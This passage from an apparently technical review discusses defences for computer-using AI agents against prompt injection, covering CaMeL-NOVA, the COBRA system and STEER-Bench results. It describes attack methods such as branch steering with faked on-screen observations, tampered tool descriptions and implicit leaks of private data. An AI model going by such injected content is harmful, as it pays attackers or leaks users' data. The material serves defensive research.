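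They also tested Jev, a model that returns the probability of each choice and can't write free text. Jev resisted most claims but not the strongest claims of popularity. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) tested prompt injections on the same model and found some effects, but confirmed successes were rare under the conditions it describes. Limiting a model's output to a choice doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing that choice.

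### Choosing between tools

Agents also choose between tools that do the same job, and they rely heavily on the providers' descriptions. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that the best predictor of a tool's selection was how closely its description matched the request. Swapping descriptions between tools moved Gemini's choices by an average total variation distance of 0.338, meaning about a third of its selections went to a different tool. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites a result by Faghih and colleagues that editing a description can increase a tool's use more than tenfold.

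A fixed plan doesn't solve this problem, because the planner reads the tool descriptions before it writes the plan. Girrens and Wang's SPA can hide the descriptions, but then it completes far fewer tasks.

### Turning an answer into a branch

Planners can allow for information they don't have yet by writing branches. Agents that operate a screen need many of them, since a planner that can't see the screen has to allow for login pages, pop-ups and failed clicks. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built CaMeL-NOVA, the system described in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, to write such plans. For the battery order, part of a plan might look like this, with simplified names:

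```
1  screen  = look_at_screen("What is the delivery status?")
2  arrived = verify(screen, "The parcel has been delivered")
3  if arrived:
4      pay_seller()
5  else:
6      stop()
```

On line 1, a reader that can process images describes the screen. On line 2, another isolated model compares that description with the planner's statement and returns true or false (the implementation also allows "unknown"). On line 3, ordinary software uses the answer to choose a branch. The planner never sees the screen, so on-screen text can't add a line to the program.

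But whether the agent pays now depends on the answer. If a page makes the reader report a delivery that hasn't happened, the program runs line 4 as written.

A plan with k yes-or-no checks can have up to 2ᵏ paths, though nested branches usually allow fewer. CaMeL-NOVA's plans averaged 39.7 branches and 41.1 tool calls, compared with 3.7 and 4.9 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in CaMeL-NOVA's plans were fallbacks that didn't run. These fallbacks help the agent handle surprises, but they may also give an attacker more paths to steer it towards.

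Branch steering can also leak information through an implicit flow. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a program sends an outsider a 1 in one branch and a 0 in the other. If an injection makes the reader's answer depend on private notes, the outsider learns one bit about the notes.

An attacker still has less freedom here than against an ordinary agent. Foerster and colleagues point out that the attacker can only use actions in the plan, and that some attacks need several false observations that are consistent with each other. Misleading a routine check that appears in many plans is easier than guiding an agent through every step of a bank transfer.

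### What CaMeL-NOVA completes

Foerster and colleagues tested their system, CaMeL-NOVA, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, completed 24.4% of them by itself. With UI-TARS as the reader and up to three attempts per task, CaMeL-NOVA completed 29.0%, which the researchers describe as a 19% improvement.

This comparison favours CaMeL-NOVA, because the unprotected agent appears to have had only one attempt. Both scores also include 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes. Of the other 339 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 on its first attempt, and UI-TARS alone completed about 60.

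Protection reduced task completion more for a stronger model. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, CaMeL-NOVA completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. Achieving the higher rate in practice requires someone to be able to tell which attempt succeeded, and some attempts may already have changed something by then.

The planner mattered much more than the reader. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different readers completed between 65% and 68.3% within five attempts. Without the instructions and tools for writing branches, CaMeL completed 11 of those tasks within three attempts, compared with 35 for CaMeL-NOVA. A version based on FIDES, which chooses one step at a time, did about as well as CaMeL-NOVA but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

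### Checking the observation twice

To catch false observations, Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the reader's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and asking a second, independent model to check it. Attacks got past both checks. Stricter settings caused more false alarms on ordinary tasks, and one attack succeeded even when the researchers strongly favoured security over usefulness. With the second model, the system used 6.57 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

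These checks depend on recognizing deception, so they have the same weakness as filters, which depend on recognizing injections. A more reliable approach is to limit what each branch can do if its condition turns out to be false.

### Checking the arguments

For agents that call named tools, CaMeL's policies can already check where arguments came from. ROPE, as Ma and colleagues describe it, specializes in this, tracking the origin of each sensitive argument and blocking the call if the value came from untrusted content instead of the user. Either system could stop the payment to the attacker's account if someone had listed the account number as sensitive.

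*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests seven defences against attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. To include CaMeL, the researchers had to write policies requiring arguments such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields, and label the fields in every tool's results. A defence that performs well in such a test may do worse in a product whose developer labels fields less carefully.

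Agents that click on a screen are harder to protect because a click has only a position, whereas sending an email is a named action with a recipient. The same click could open a preview or submit a payment, so Foerster and colleagues ran CaMeL-NOVA without policies.

### Setting limits for each branch

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, solve part of this problem by checking what leaves the computer instead of what the agent clicks. Their system, COBRA, covers two channels. One is HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to send requests to websites. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. COBRA works as follows:

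1. The user approves descriptions of the websites and tools the agent may use. An approved "sitemap" lists the operations on a site, such as posting a comment, and the fields each one needs. COBRA stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each description and asks again if the description changes.
2. The planner writes a branching program before any model sees untrusted content from the task. If the program needs an important value that neither the user nor an authorized source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it.
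3. Ordinary software finds the branches in the program. The planner then attaches limits to each one, such as the sites it may contact, the tools it may call and the values it may put in each field.
4. As the program runs, a reader reports what is on the screen in a fixed format. Ordinary software uses the report to choose a branch and switches on that branch's limits. Limits from nested branches add up, and permissions expire when the program leaves a branch.
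5. Every outgoing web request and tool call passes through a checkpoint that compares it with the current limits. If a branch allows a payment of $40, the checkpoint blocks one of $80.

In the battery example, COBRA should detect that the payment depends on a condition that only an untrusted page can confirm, and ask the user before it commits to the plan. If the plan does rely on the page, a false delivery notice could still cause an early payment. But the branch would allow only a payment to the right seller for the right amount, which reduces what an attacker gains by faking the notice.

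### STEER-Bench

To test COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues created STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medical doses. They ran some tasks in several configurations, for a total of 199 attack cases. An attack counted as successful if the simulated site recorded the harmful outcome, so no language model had to judge the results.

The two comparison systems, an ordinary agent and CaMeL-NOVA, could run 74 of the 199 attack cases. Attacks succeeded in 67 of the 74 (90.5%) against the ordinary agent and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. CaMeL-NOVA's fixed plan made almost no difference because most of the attacks used actions already in the plan, and CaMeL-NOVA had no policies to restrict them.

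The researchers then removed one protection at a time and repeated the attacks it was meant to stop:

| Protection removed | Attack cases | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on field values | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 67% |
| Shared limits for web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rules about which sources to trust | 33 | 55% |
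| Detection of changed descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from reading | 9 | 67% |
| Expiry of permissions after a branch | 10 | 100% |
| Combined limits in nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Overall, 174 of the 199 attacks (87.4%) succeeded when the relevant protection was missing. In the suites with success rates below 100%, other checks blocked some attacks. These results are good evidence that each protection stops some attacks that the others don't, but weaker evidence about attackers in general, since COBRA's designers built the attacks around its components.

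COBRA wrongly blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 cases without an attack, all involving changes between branches or nested branches. It kept a reported 97% of ordinary utility, excluding requests with missing information, where the correct behavior was to stop and ask. COBRA asked in 20 of 22 such cases, and in none of 11 cases where the request was complete.

In a follow-up test, COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks when the user answered by supplying the missing value. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time. Many people would probably give the second answer, because looking up the value themselves defeats much of the purpose of having an assistant.

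### Are the limits right?

The checkpoints are ordinary software, but a language model writes the limits they enforce. To check these limits, the researchers wrote the correct ones by hand for 30 cases before running COBRA. COBRA's limits gave the right decision on every test in 28 cases. They blocked something the user had authorized in one of the remaining cases and allowed something the user had not authorized in the other.

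The overly permissive case matters more, because the checkpoint would let an attack through unnoticed. With only one such case in 30, the true rate could be as high as about 17%. An attacker would also need to find a task where the mistake would be useful, which is presumably why no attack in the main test succeeded.

The limits also depend on how much information COBRA has about a website. Without sitemaps, COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted. Of 19 attacks from WASP, it blocked the five that contacted another site, but the 14 that misused a permitted site succeeded. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19.

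Few websites publish such descriptions, so Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that drafts them by exploring a site. Its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks in one benchmark and 18 of 26 in another. Someone still has to review each draft, and an operation or field missing from it can't have a limit.

### How many tasks COBRA completes

The researchers also tested COBRA on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with added tools, with up to five attempts per task. COBRA restricted only which sites the agent could contact.

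| Model operating the screen | Ordinary agent | COBRA | COBRA's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% | Kimi K2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 |

The improvement with UI-TARS came from adding a much stronger planner, so it doesn't show that the protection leaves task completion unharmed. The two rows that use the same model throughout are a fairer test. In those, Kimi K2.5 completed about 40% fewer tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 about a quarter fewer.

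Most of this loss seems to come from planning without seeing the screen. With GPT-5 as the planner, COBRA completed 78 tasks on the first attempt and another 55 on later ones. When it wrote five plans at once and merged them into a single program with more fallbacks, it completed 105 on the first attempt. The planning cost rose from $0.33 to $0.59 per task. More fallbacks also give an attacker more branches to steer, but COBRA sets limits for each.

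### What COBRA can't check

COBRA can't determine whether a branch's condition is true. If both branches lead to permitted requests, a false observation can still cause the wrong one to run. COBRA also doesn't count operations, so it may allow the same permitted payment twice. This could happen without an attacker if a confirmation gets lost and the plan tries another route, but the researchers didn't test this case.

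It also cannot judge the meaning of free text. A branch that is allowed to post a comment can post an offensive or misleading one, because harmful and harmless comments go to the same address in the same field. Two more WASP attacks were of this kind, and COBRA's protection did not cover them.

The effects of a request on someone else's server are also hidden. In MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,223 attacks through malicious tools, COBRA blocked all 1,210 that changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. In the other 13, the harmful call was identical to the legitimate one, but the server handled it differently. The agent completed 79% of the ordinary tasks in this test with COBRA and 100% without enforcement. The drop occurred mainly because the planner failed to write a suitable plan.

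Some important values never appear in a request. A checkout request may list the items but not the total price, so COBRA would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could imitate it. Email programs and programs that write files directly can also bypass both checkpoints, although the fixed plan still restricts what they do.

Coding agents present a similar difficulty because they often act through free-form shell commands. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another defence, Progent, to such an agent, and neither measurably improved security on 200 attack cases. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations. Flowsh, which was designed for shells, did much better in its own tests.

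### Attackers who adapt

COBRA, CaMeL and Progent are all out-of-band defences, which enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had tested such defences mostly on fixed sets of attacks, as they once did with the trained models and filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke. Some adaptive tests existed, including one by Progent's creators. Ma and colleagues published theirs on CaMeL and other defences the same month, but there was no standard test for the whole group.

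Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. The check itself is ordinary software, but a language model writes the permissions and can update them after seeing a tool's results. The adapted attack targeted that model. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the tasks came from three AgentDojo suites. The average attack success rates over three runs were:

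| Suite | No defence | Progent | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced successful attacks by a factor of about six, and adapting the attack didn't make it more successful on average. The researchers suspect the text aimed at the permission-writing model was less persuasive to the agent, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The workspace suite adds little evidence, because the attacks there failed against the small model even without protection.

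Protection also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, with all of the loss in the Slack and workspace suites. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The test covered one defence, one small model and one kind of adapted attack, with only eight user tasks per suite. It left out attacks that use only actions the agent is already allowed to take, which Narisetty and colleagues plan to study next. Branch steering is one such attack, so Progent's result can't show how well COBRA's limits would hold against an attacker who knew them and kept trying.
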